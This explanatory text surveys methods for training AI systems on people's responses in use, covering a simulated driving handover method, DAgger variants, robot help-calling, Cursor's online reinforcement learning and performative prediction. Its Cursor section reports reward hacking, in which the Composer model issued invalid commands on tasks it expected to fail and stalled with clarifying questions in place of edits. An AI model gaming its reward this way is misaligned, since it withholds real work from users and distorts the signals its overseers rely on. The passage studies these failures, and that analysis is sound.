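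The AI seems to estimate its partner's skill. The researchers could tell from its internal state whether a simulated partner came from early or late in training. When they applied the same test to human partners, the people classed as most skilled reported the most experience with Overcooked, on average. With a skilled simulated partner, the AI put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to help fill it. With a weak one, it took the onion to another pot so that at least one soup would get finished.

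None of the five rivals was trained on human data, so the study can't show whether recordings would have improved this AI further. The AI's estimate of skill also covers only one way people differ. A skilled player who wants tomato soup, or who has started to leave all the onions to the AI, might look the same to it as any other skilled player.

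## A simulated driver: offline training followed by on-policy training

In the cooking game, retraining on people's responses to the current AI remained a proposal. Straitouri and colleagues developed a method based on a similar idea for a task in which a person and a machine take turns driving. The machine policy and the triage policy first learn from records of a person driving alone, then continue learning while the person and the machine share the driving. The researchers tested the method on a simulated person, whom they programmed in one scenario to overlook cars when control switches. Because they programmed the person's behaviour, we know exactly what the records of solo driving leave out.

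### The road, the costs and the two drivers

The simulated road has three lanes made up of cells, each containing plain road, grass, a stone or a car. At every step, the vehicle moves forward one row, and whoever is in control steers left, straight on or right. A trip lasts 20 steps. The penalty for entering a cell is 0 for road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for a car. A car cell stands for a dangerously close approach, not a crash, so the trip continues.

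The state s consists of the visible cells, which are the current cell and the 18 cells in the next six rows. The human policy π_H(a | s) and the machine policy π_M(a | s) give the probability of each action a in that state. The machine policy is a small neural network that can learn to plan ahead. The simulated person looks only at the next row and picks the cell that seems to carry the lowest penalty, breaking ties at random. Each driver may also misperceive some cells, for example by mistaking cars or grass for plain road.

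There is also a control cost, a penalty for each step that a particular driver is in control, which lets a designer express a preference between drivers. If the penalty is 1 per step for the machine and 0 for the person, the machine should take over only when doing so reduces the other costs by more than the penalty.

### How the system picks a driver

The triage policy compares what the rest of the trip should cost with each driver in control of the next step:

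Q_M(s) = k_M + Σ π_M(a | s) × q(s, a)

Q_H(s) = k_H + Σ π_H(a | s) × q(s, a)

Here k_M and k_H are the control costs, and q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a now plus all later costs. The machine drives when Q_M(s) is no higher than Q_H(s). The standard deferral rule is similar but judges each case separately. On the road, each choice affects which cells the vehicle can reach later, so it may be worth driving on grass, at a cost of 2, to stay clear of a car two rows ahead. During training, the system also picks the driver with the higher expected cost with a small probability, ε/2, to keep learning about both.

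Researchers call this kind of method actor-critic. The actor is the machine policy, which chooses how to steer. The critic is a second network that estimates Q_M and Q_H, and the triage policy follows directly from these estimates. If the critic's estimates for the person are wrong, the system will hand over control at the wrong moments.

### Two objectives that differ in one term

Stage one uses records of 60,000 trips by the simulated person alone. It looks for the policies with the lowest average cost over the situations in those records:

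stage one: minimise Σ f_alone(s) × v(s)

stage two: minimise Σ f_combined(s) × v(s)

In both lines, v(s) is the expected cost of the rest of the trip from state s when the triage policy chooses the driver at each step. Stage one uses f_alone(s), the frequency of state s when the person drives alone, while stage two uses f_combined(s), its frequency when the person and the machine share the driving.

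A person who overlooks cars often gets close to them when driving alone. Stage one, offline training, weights those situations by how often they appear in the records, even if the machine will later avoid most of them. Stage two, on-policy training, weights them by how often they currently occur, which corrects for the change in the mix of situations.

Both formulas calculate v(s) from the same human policy, π_H, regardless of who was driving a moment earlier, so neither includes a change in how the person responds. In stage two, any new behaviour enters through the data, because all the person's actions are now recorded while they share the driving.

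### Why stage one can't detect a changed driver

Stage one has to estimate how the combined system would do from trips it never drove. It does this with an importance ratio, which compares how likely the combined system and the person alone were to take the recorded action:

r = ( g × π_M(a | s) + (1 − g) × π_H(a | s) ) / π_H(a | s)

Here g is 1 if the triage policy would put the machine in control and 0 if it would leave the person in control. Suppose g is 1 and the person steered left in a situation where they do so half the time. If the machine would steer left 90% of the time, r is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so what followed counts for more. If the machine would steer left 10% of the time, r is 0.2.

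When the person would be in control, g is 0 and the ratio becomes π_H / π_H, which is always 1. Stage one therefore uses the old record of the person's driving without adjustment. If the person drives differently after a handover, the correct ratio would be their new policy divided by their old one, but the old records contain no information about the new policy.

Even knowing the new policy might not be enough. If the person never steered towards a visible car when driving alone, the records contain no such action to reweight. Straitouri and colleagues assume that the person sometimes takes every action the combined system might take. But their simulated person, as they describe it, breaks this assumption even without a change in behaviour. It always picks the cell that looks best in the next row, so it never drives onto grass to avoid a car further ahead when plain road is within reach.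 A machine that plans ahead should sometimes do this, but it can only try the move in stage two.

### Emphatic weightings

One step's ratio is not enough, because an early choice changes which situations come later. The method therefore carries the ratios forward in a running total called an emphatic weighting. With every recorded state counted equally as a starting point, the critic's version is:

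Fₜ = 1 + rₜ₋₁ × Fₜ₋₁

In a three-step example, the triage policy would choose the person, then the machine, then the person. The first step has a weight of 1. The person's ratio is 1, so the second step has a weight of 2. If the machine's ratio at the second step is 1.8, the third step has a weight of 1 + 1.8 × 2, or 4.6. With a ratio of 0.2, the third step's weight would be only 1.4, because the combined system would rarely have reached that step by that route.

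These weights can become very uneven. Ten machine steps in a row, each with a ratio of 1.8, multiply the weight by about 357, so a few trips can dominate what the system learns.

For the actor, Straitouri and colleagues use a version that adds 1 only on steps where the machine would be in control. This does not match their derivation, in which the actor's weight should equal F on the machine's steps and zero on the person's. In the three-step example, the weights should be 0, 2 and 0, but their rule gives 0, 1 and 1.8, so it adjusts the machine's steering for the third step, when the person would be driving. Stage two does not use these weights, so the error affects only stage one. It may have made the offline results worse than necessary and stage two look more useful as a result.

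The researchers also calculated the stage-one weights from the simulated person's true action probabilities, which a real designer would not know. They suggest that a designer could estimate these by counting how often the person took each action in each state. But 19 cells with four possible contents each make about 275 billion possible views, and 60,000 trips of 20 steps contain only 1.2 million steps. Most views would appear once or never, so the designer would need a model that generalises from similar views, and it would make the kinds of error found in the cooking game's clones.

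### Learning while the person and machine drive

Stage two needs no ratios, since the combined system produces its own data. After each step, the critic compares its earlier estimate with what happened:

error = cost of this step + Q(next state, next driver) − Q(this state, this driver)

The critic then moves its estimate slightly towards the new figure. Suppose its estimated cost of handing over to the person was 4. The person takes over and drives close to a car, which costs 10 plus a control cost of 1, and the critic estimates that the rest of the trip will cost 3. The error is 11 + 3 − 4, or 10. If the critic corrects a tenth of the error each time, its estimate rises to 5. After enough bad handovers, the estimated cost of handing over to the person exceeds that of leaving the machine in control, so the machine keeps control.

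The actor changes only on steps that the machine drives:

new θ = old θ − α × g × ( c + v(next state) − v(this state) ) × ∇ log π_M(a | s)

Here θ is the settings of the machine's network, α is the size of the adjustment and c is the cost of the cell just entered. The last term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If the action cost more than expected, the bracket is positive and the action becomes less likely. On the person's steps, g is 0 and the machine's steering stays the same, but the critic still learns from what the person did.

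### Three scenarios

Straitouri and colleagues gave the two drivers different weaknesses in each scenario.

| Scenario | What the person overlooks | What the machine overlooks | Control cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Cars | Grass | None |
| II | Cars | Nothing | 1 for the machine |
| III | Grass always, and cars at the moment of switching | Stones | 1 for the person |

Each system trained on 60,000 offline trips and then on shared trips, 100,000 in the first two scenarios and 200,000 in the third. It was then tested on 1,000 new trips. In Scenario I, the combined system learned to use each driver where the other had a blind spot. It had lower costs than either driver alone, and the machine drove about 45% of the time.

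In Scenario II, the combined system again did better than either driver alone, but the machine drove only about 25% of the time, mostly to avoid danger. The machine could see everything in this scenario, so it probably did worse alone only because the control cost applied on all 20 steps. The benefit of sharing control here therefore depends on how much the designer values leaving the person in charge.

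Scenario III tests whether the method can adapt to a change in response. The rival system, FixSwitch, uses a machine policy that learned offline to drive the whole route and then stayed fixed. The two systems performed about equally in the first two scenarios, but the two-stage method had lower costs in the third.

### One handover, worked through

In an example from Scenario III, the third row has a stone in the middle lane and a car in the right lane. In the second row, FixSwitch hands control to the person, apparently because the machine can't see the stone. But the person has just taken over and overlooks the car. The two-stage system keeps the machine in control for that step.

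Suppose the vehicle is in the middle lane and the left cell of the third row is plain road. The machine can't tell the stone from road, so if it chooses evenly between the left and middle cells, its average cost is 2. A person who has been driving alone sees both obstacles and goes left, which has a cost of 0 plus the control cost of 1. The old records would therefore favour the handover, because the person's total cost is 1 and the machine's average is 2.

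A person who has just taken over sees the stone but not the car. The left and right cells look equally good to them, so the average cost is 5 plus the control cost, or 6. The machine should keep control, and it can hand over later, when there is no car for the person to overlook. After the first step, the person sees every car, and a forecast based on their solo driving would be right.

### What the comparison leaves open

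Straitouri and colleagues say that FixSwitch did worse because its fixed machine could not adapt to the person. But only the machine's steering was fixed. FixSwitch's triage policy was still trained in stage two, with the same lapsing person, and could have learned to avoid bad handovers. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of retraining the machine's steering in stage two, not of stage two as a whole.

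A more direct comparison, of the two-stage system before and after stage two, would mix several improvements, because stage two adapts to the lapses, lets the machine try actions missing from the records, and adds more than three times as many trips as stage one. To isolate the effect of the lapses, the researchers could have repeated Scenario III with a person who never lapsed. The first two scenarios can't provide that comparison because their blind spots and control costs also differ. The researchers also ran each method only once per scenario, so we don't know how much the results would vary with another random start.

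Scenario III also violates a theoretical assumption of the method, which is that the person's behaviour depends only on the current state (the Markov property). In this scenario, the person's reaction to a car depends on who was driving a step earlier. The critic receives the 19 visible cells and the driver it is evaluating, but not the previous driver, so it can't distinguish a person who has just taken over from one who has been driving for a while.

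In the example, the person's true cost is 6 just after taking over and 1 otherwise. If half of the person's turns in that view are fresh takeovers, the critic learns an estimate of 3.5 for both cases. The machine's cost is 2, so the system correctly avoids handing over, but it also takes control from a person who was driving well. If only a tenth are fresh takeovers, the estimate is 1.5 and the system hands over when it shouldn't.

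That mixture also depends on what the system does. Once it stops handing over control near other cars, the new data contain few moments when the person has just taken over, so the person's estimated cost falls and the handovers may start again. Adding who was driving at the previous step to the state would solve this if the person's lapse lasted only one step. If recovery took longer, the critic would also need to know how long the person had been driving again.

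### What 200,000 shared trips would require

No people took part in these experiments. The 200,000 shared trips in Scenario III, at 20 steps each, total 4 million steps. If each step took a second, a person would have to spend about 1,100 hours, or 28 working weeks, at the controls.

Some of the same researchers later paid £5,280 for 16,000 short online games, or 33p each (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*). At that rate, 200,000 trips would cost £66,000, which a car maker could easily afford. Deciding whose behaviour to record would be harder. A single driver making all the trips might get much better or worse at taking over during the 28 weeks, so the early data would be out of date by the end. If 20,000 people drove ten trips each, the system would learn how drivers behave on average when they are new to it.

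Stage two would also have to be safe, because the system uses its current policies in new driving, whereas stage one involves no new driving. At the start, ε is 0.1, so the system deliberately picks the driver it rates as worse on 5% of steps, or about once per trip. It then reduces ε in proportion to one over the square root of time. The total over stage two is roughly 200 such choices if time means steps, or 900 if it means trips.

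Most of the danger would probably come from choices the system rated highly. After stage one, it would hand over control near other cars because the person in the records always noticed them, and it would keep doing so until enough close approaches had changed the critic's estimates. In the simulation, each close approach carries a 10-point penalty. On a real road, a designer would need a driving simulator, a closed track or an independent way to stop the car, at least until the system had learned when not to hand over. There may also be more efficient ways to collect this kind of data than running hundreds of thousands of complete trips.

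### Learning when to switch without retraining the machine

Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, took on a smaller problem. Three of the four researchers on the two-stage method also worked on this one. It leaves the machine's steering alone and learns only when to switch, by minimising the sum of three costs at each step:

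cost = cost of the action + cost of control + cost of switching

Unlike the two-stage method, it takes the previous driver into account when choosing the next one, so it can avoid unnecessary switches. It also learns about the drivers and the road separately, so a company with many drivers on similar roads could pool what it learned about the roads and still fit a separate switching policy to each driver.

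At the start of each trip, the method works out which driver behaviours are consistent with the data so far and plans for the most favourable of them. If a driver does worse than assumed, the new data rule out that assumption. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the method's total cost exceeds that of the best possible switching policy by at most an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Four times as many steps would double this limit and halve the limit per step.

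The guarantee would provide little reassurance in a real car. When the method has little data on a driver, it assumes they drive well, so it learns that a driver is poor by letting them drive. The guaranteed limit also rises with the number of possible states, and with 275 billion states it would be far too loose to be useful.

The guarantee also depends on the Markov assumption. The lapse in Scenario III would make the person's actions depend on the previous driver, which the model does not allow. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), an earlier version of the work, also covers the simpler case in which the designer already knows the human policy, but a policy known only from solo driving would not include the lapse. The designer sets the penalty for switching in advance, and the method does not learn it from the person's driving. If that penalty is the same for every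 handover, the system will avoid handovers on an empty road as much as those next to a car. Balazadeh and colleagues tested their method only in simulations, one of which paired simulated human drivers with machine drivers in an obstacle-avoidance task.

In both methods, the person can't take the wheel on their own initiative. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) adds this possibility by including the person's tendency to override the machine. When this tendency is stronger, the rule predicts that the person will step in even if human control has a smaller advantage. Records of people driving alone can't show this tendency because it is part of their response to the machine.

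### A later test with people

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues did test a shared system on people, though it did not switch control between the person and the AI. In their game, a fire spreads across a ten-by-ten map of forest, and the player chooses one burning tile to extinguish at each step. An AI scores the burning tiles and blocks those with lower scores, and the player picks from the rest. A single setting determines how close to the best score a tile must be, and it can range from allowing any burning tile to allowing only the highest-scoring one.

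The 1,600 participants played ten games each, with various settings. At the best setting, they scored about 30% better than people with a free choice, who did much worse than the AI alone. They also scored 2.3% better than the AI alone, a small but statistically significant gain.

This way of sharing a task needs far less data because the researchers had only one number to choose. They proved that a small change in that number can change the average score only by a limited amount, so testing a few values can rule out whole ranges. In effect, they tuned the system on people's responses while those people were using it, which is what stage two is meant to do for a much larger set of choices.

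Their proof allows for people responding to the choices on the screen, but it still assumes that they respond to the same choices in the same way whatever the overall setting. Someone who had played for weeks with very few choices might stop studying the map. The experiment could not detect this, because each person played only ten games and the setting varied from game to game. For the same reason, the games with a free choice were not a true record of people working alone.

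### How real drivers take back control

The lapse in Scenario III is an assumption, but experiments with drivers support the general idea. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues had an automated system drive a simulated car for more than a minute while the driver did another task with their eyes off the road. Drivers then took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard, such as a place where a pedestrian might step out. Another group drove manually throughout.

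Eye tracking showed that the manual drivers detected nearly 40% more hazards than the drivers given four seconds' notice. Drivers needed at least eight seconds' notice to anticipate hazards as well as the manual group. This comparison tests the fixed-human assumption, which fails for short handovers but seems to hold again after about eight seconds. The results may be close to the worst case, since the drivers taking over had been told not to look at the road at all.

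Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, got a more encouraging result with six seconds' notice. Their 21 drivers, averaging about 21 years old, played solitaire, read, held a mock phone call or did nothing extra while the car drove itself. An alert then signalled them to take over and showed a picture of the hazard ahead. They noticed 92% to 96% of the hazards. The four conditions did not differ significantly, even though those who played solitaire had looked away from the road for 51 seconds on average and those with no task for 12.

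The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a driver who has seen a picture of the hazard knows what to look for. Knodler and colleagues say that the result might not hold without the specific alert. They had no group that drove manually throughout, so the study can't show whether the drivers did as well as they would have without automation. Each person drove twice in each condition, so a difference of four percentage points is fewer than two hazards, and the study could have missed a moderate effect of distraction.

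The simulated person recovers too quickly compared with these drivers. The simulated lapse lasts one step and affects only awareness of cars, whereas real awareness returns gradually, and sooner for some things than for others. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watching traffic videos needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of the cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds.

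Drivers also have to respond well to the hazards they notice. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites a study in which people looked further ahead while the car steered itself, but drove less steadily around an obstacle after taking over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites another in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. A critic trained on the outcomes of actual handovers could detect these problems without identifying their cause, provided its data covered enough of the trip after each handover. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* notes that most of the evidence comes from simulators, so recovery times on real roads may differ.

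A slower recovery would change the best triage policy. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 125 metres in eight seconds, so the machine would have to start the handover well before the person was needed. In the simulated task, the person takes over at once and the system detects only what is within the next six rows. If each row takes a second to cross, it can give at most six seconds' notice of a hazard. Keeping the machine in control for one more step solves the problem in Scenario III, but a real driver might still be looking for the car seven seconds later.

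## Robots and code completion trained on people's responses in use

Training in the second stage of the simulated driving task used 200,000 shared trips, all with a programmed person. Robot researchers have collected this kind of data from real people for more than a decade. At least one software company now retrains its models on users' responses several times a day.

### Why a copied policy drifts

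The simplest way to train a robot is to have it copy an expert's recorded actions. The cloned cooks were trained this way, and some got stuck in positions that no recorded player had been in. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain how quickly such errors can add up in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

Suppose a copied driving policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert met. One mistake can put the car somewhere the expert never went, such as half off the road. The policy has no example to follow there, so it may go on making mistakes until the trip ends. If a trip has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then:

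cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

A trip of T steps has T chances for a first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, a trip of 100 steps could have up to 10 more mistakes on average than the expert's, and a trip of 200 steps up to 40 more. In some tasks, errors do grow this fast.

Adding more recordings of an expert may not improve a policy trained to copy that expert. In a racing game where the track floats in space, Ross and colleagues trained a policy to copy a person's steering. It kept falling off the track however many laps they added to the training data, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, they trained a policy to copy a planning program, and it often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped from a distance, so the recordings didn't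 show how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

### Expert answers where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues proposed a solution called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, they train a policy to copy the expert in the ordinary way. In each later round, the current policy acts, and the expert says what they would have done in every situation it reaches. The researchers add these answers to the earlier data and train the next policy on all of it. In the racing game, with about one lap of data per round, the policy had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

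A policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself has a better guarantee:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the expert chooses every action after it. With u = 2 and an error rate of 0.1%, the added cost is at most 0.2 over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200, so doubling the length of the trip doubles the limit instead of quadrupling it. DAgger comes within a fixed amount of this guarantee if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to u × T.

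The two limits are not directly comparable, because ε is measured in different situations in each. An ε of 0.1% may be harder to reach in the situations a policy gets itself into than on the expert's own laps. The improvement also depends on the expert being able to recover from a mistake. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the second limit is no better than the first.

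*DreamVLA* (2026) shows how much the choice of situations can matter when the amount of data stays the same. It trained two policies for a simulated humanoid on 800 recordings each, the first using only successful runs by the expert and the second using 200 offline recordings and 600 collected over three DAgger rounds. In 100 trials per task, the first policy never succeeded on two of the four tasks, while the second succeeded 54% and 18% of the time on them. On the other two tasks, the first policy succeeded 54% and 57% of the time and the second 60% and 69%, but these differences could be chance.

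The expert in that experiment was not a person, so sharing the task could not tire or confuse it. DAgger corrects for a change in the mix of situations, but it still assumes that sharing the task doesn't change how the expert responds to a given situation.

### How shared control changes a person's driving

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this assumption fails when the expert is a person. In DAgger, a weighted coin toss at each step determines whether the expert's action or the learner's takes effect. If the learner always has control, turning the steering wheel does nothing, so the person gets no feedback. If control switches back and forth, the car responds to only some of the person's movements, which feels like a delay in the steering.

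People adapt to sharing control, and the training data then include the adapted behaviour. Someone who notices they have only partial control may steer harder to compensate. Pilots trying to steady an aircraft can make it swing further with each correction, and Kelly and colleagues warn that shared control could produce a similar effect.

In an alternative method, human-gated DAgger, the person acts as the triage policy, deciding who drives. The learner drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the person's actions during these corrections go into the training data.

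Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. All three policies started from 10,000 recorded actions and then had five rounds of further training, each adding about 2,000 actions. In simulation, the human-gated policy improved faster and more steadily. The ordinary DAgger policy became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more often, choosing about 56% of the actions by the fifth round.

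The researchers suspect that the apparent steering delay had made the person's actions worse by then. But they inferred this from how well the policies drove, without comparing the person's steering under the two methods. The methods also recorded different moments. Every new example in human-gated DAgger came from a correction, so its examples may have been more useful even if the person steered equally well under both methods.

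Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car, with simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 samples of driving, the copied policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. They say this is too little data for firm conclusions.

Researchers can also use the person's interventions to estimate when the system should not be driving. The learner was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over. They set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these measurements. When the simulated car started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold, it had 12 times as many collisions per metre as when it started below it, and left the road 20 times as often. Kelly and colleagues suggest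 switching to a safer controller when disagreement exceeds the threshold. This rule would be based on how people behave when they share the driving with the system, not on records of people driving alone.

Human-gated DAgger needs someone who can spot danger and react quickly, which many drivers can't do in the first seconds after looking away. It suits slower work better, such as folding clothes. Su, Zhu and colleagues used it in *DeMaVLA* (2026) to train a clothes-folding robot that succeeded in 92.5% of trials, compared with 76.3% for a rival model. The two models also differed in design and earlier training, so the human corrections may explain only part of the gap. In *RaC* (2025), operators first move the robot back to a familiar position and then complete the step, so the policy learns to recover as well as to do the task.

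### A robot that calls for help

In *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an AI monitor decides when a person should step in to help two-armed robots. The robots pack a pencil box, stack rings on a peg, and draw and discard mahjong tiles. They first learned from attempts in a simulated copy of the workstation. The monitor watches the real robots through cameras. If a failure has disturbed the objects, it has the robot try a recovery it has already learned, such as pushing down a stuck ring. If that doesn't work, or if the robot has only stalled, the monitor calls an operator to demonstrate what to do.

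After each round, the researchers retrained the robots on the operators' demonstrations and the robots' own successful runs, then tested each version 20 times per task.

| | Pencil box | Stack rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on real runs | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After DAgger rounds | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| With learned recoveries switched on | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

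The rise to 77.5% is far too large to be chance. The rise from there to 87.5% is less certain, because it is eight more successes in 80 trials. Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison robot on an equal amount of extra simulation data, as *DreamVLA* did with its expert recordings. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having more data, or from having any real data, rather than from collecting it where the robot failed.

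On the tile-drawing task, operators had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. Seven attempts are too few to show that the robot no longer needed help, because a robot that needed help in a quarter of its attempts would still have about a 13% chance of getting through seven without any.

One operator can look after several robots, and so may have to take over a scene they haven't been watching. This should matter less than it does in driving, because a jammed pencil stays where it is while the operator works out what happened. But as the robots improve, operators will face the problem Bainbridge described, in which the failures are stranger and operators have had less practice at handling them. Demonstrations from the first round may therefore not predict how well operators will do later.

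### Cursor's code suggestions

Robot researchers have to pay operators for each correction, but a software company gets responses from its users all day. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing. According to the company, Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

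In the company's account, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simple version of the reward they used for retraining. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. The actual reward also depends on how long the suggestion is and whether it leads to further ones.

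This is on-policy reinforcement learning, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects new responses. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The company reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303, so rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. This is an improvement if programmers find unwanted suggestions distracting, but it comes almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

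An acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether the code works, is secure, or saved the programmer time. Someone may accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it, or accept a line with a bug they would not have written themselves. The rate would also rise if programmers read suggestions less carefully. Retraining would then reward the model for a change in its users, and the company's figures would show an improvement.

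### Exploiting the reward

Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Cursor usually trains such models in simulated coding environments. A computer is easy to simulate, but a model of its user would introduce errors, as the cloned cooks did. Cursor therefore turns real users' reactions into rewards. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running a set of tests on it.

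The company compared versions of Composer by giving them to different users. With the retrained version, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. Users may bring harder tasks to a model as it improves, which would distort a comparison of one month with the next but not a side-by-side comparison. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether someone accepted it, although edits with unnoticed bugs stay in the code too.

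Cursor describes two ways Composer learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. If a finished task scored 1 and a failed one scored −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average, while an invalid command would score 0. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

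In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave the model no reason ever to stop asking them, and it began to edit much less often. The company noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also favours doing nothing over making a risky suggestion, but its designers intended that effect and chose the 25% threshold themselves, whereas the effect in Composer was accidental.

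Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in real use than in a simulated test, because people who need working code will complain. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both of their examples it did not. The exploits they found were also fairly easy to see, since a chart clearly shows when a model stops editing. If a model learned to make faulty code look convincing, users might complain less and keep more of its edits.

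New data every few hours can correct for many changes in how users respond, but not all slow ones. If programmers gradually lose the ability to spot mistakes, each new version will train on the judgements of slightly less skilled users. A side-by-side test of two versions would not reveal the decline, because both would draw on the same pool of users. To detect it, Cursor would need an independent check of the code or a group of programmers who work without the model.

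### Models that change their own training data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of this kind of loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the data that appear when a model with settings θ is in use. Retraining means finding the best model for the data that the current model produces, then repeating this with the new one. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model:

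stable: θ* minimises the average loss on D(θ*)

best: θ° minimises the average loss on D(θ), where D changes with θ

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on the data it would itself produce.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum, so the higher it is, the more precisely the data determine the best model. β is the upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining settles if people react weakly enough to keep this ratio below 1. If any of these conditions fails, it may never settle.

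Suppose moderators working alone remove 70% of a certain kind of post. A website then shows them an AI's prediction of how likely they are to remove each one. Their removal rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point for every point the prediction is above 50%. The first model learns from data on moderators working alone, and each later model learns only from what moderators did with the previous one. The formula is the same as in Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example.

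| Model | Prediction | Moderators' removal rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Second | 75% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| Third | 76.3% | 76.6% | 0.179 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Best | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

In this example, the prediction from data on people working alone is five points too low. Retraining once on data from the combined system reduces the gap to 1.3 points, and each further round removes three quarters of what is left.

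### Why a stable model need not be the best

The best model in the table predicts a 90% removal rate when moderators remove 80%. It has a lower squared error than the stable model because it leads moderators to agree with each other more, which makes their decisions easier to predict. Retraining would never produce this model, because it would lower the prediction from 90% to 80% and then keep lowering it to 76.7%.

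"Best" here only means easiest to predict. If 70% of these posts break the rules, the moderators were removing the right number before they had the AI. At the stable point, they wrongly remove at least 6.7 of every 100 posts, and with the "best" model they wrongly remove at least ten. The website could see from its records that predictions matched decisions perfectly at the stable point, but not that the decisions had become worse.

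Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models are close together when people react only slightly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining reliably converges to the only stable point, and that point has the highest loss of any model. This can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

There may also be no stable model. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict the chance that a certain kind of scan will be misread. If the prediction is 50% or more, a second reader checks the scans and catches every mistake. Otherwise, the only reader misreads them all. A prediction of 100% leads to no mistakes, so the next model predicts 0%. That leads to mistakes on every scan, so the model after that predicts 100% again.

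The sharp threshold causes the problem. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that there may be no stable point whenever decisions depend on a sharp threshold. Deferral rules generally use one, including those that track an expert's recent record. A small change in the estimated accuracy of the person or the AI can move a whole group of cases from one to the other, so the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that such a rule will settle after repeated retraining.

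Training on all the data so far, as DAgger does, gives a different result. In the hospital example, the predictions would run 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40% and so on, approaching 50%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a more general result for "no-regret" training methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. DAgger's guarantee relies on the same property. Picking at random from the models a no-regret method produces gives a mixture that is close to stable, however people react. But stability again achieves little. In the hospital, a prediction of about 50% is right on average over many rounds, yet in each round either all of the scans are misread or none are.

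### Retraining on decisions that an AI has influenced

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) applies the theory to companies that train an AI on their experts' decisions. The experts then use the AI as an adviser, and the company retrains it on the decisions they make with its advice. The right answer to each case stays the same, but the company never sees it. Each new model is better than the last if the experts improve on the AI's advice, and worse if their decisions are worse than the advice. In both cases, the company sees its AI agreeing closely with its experts.

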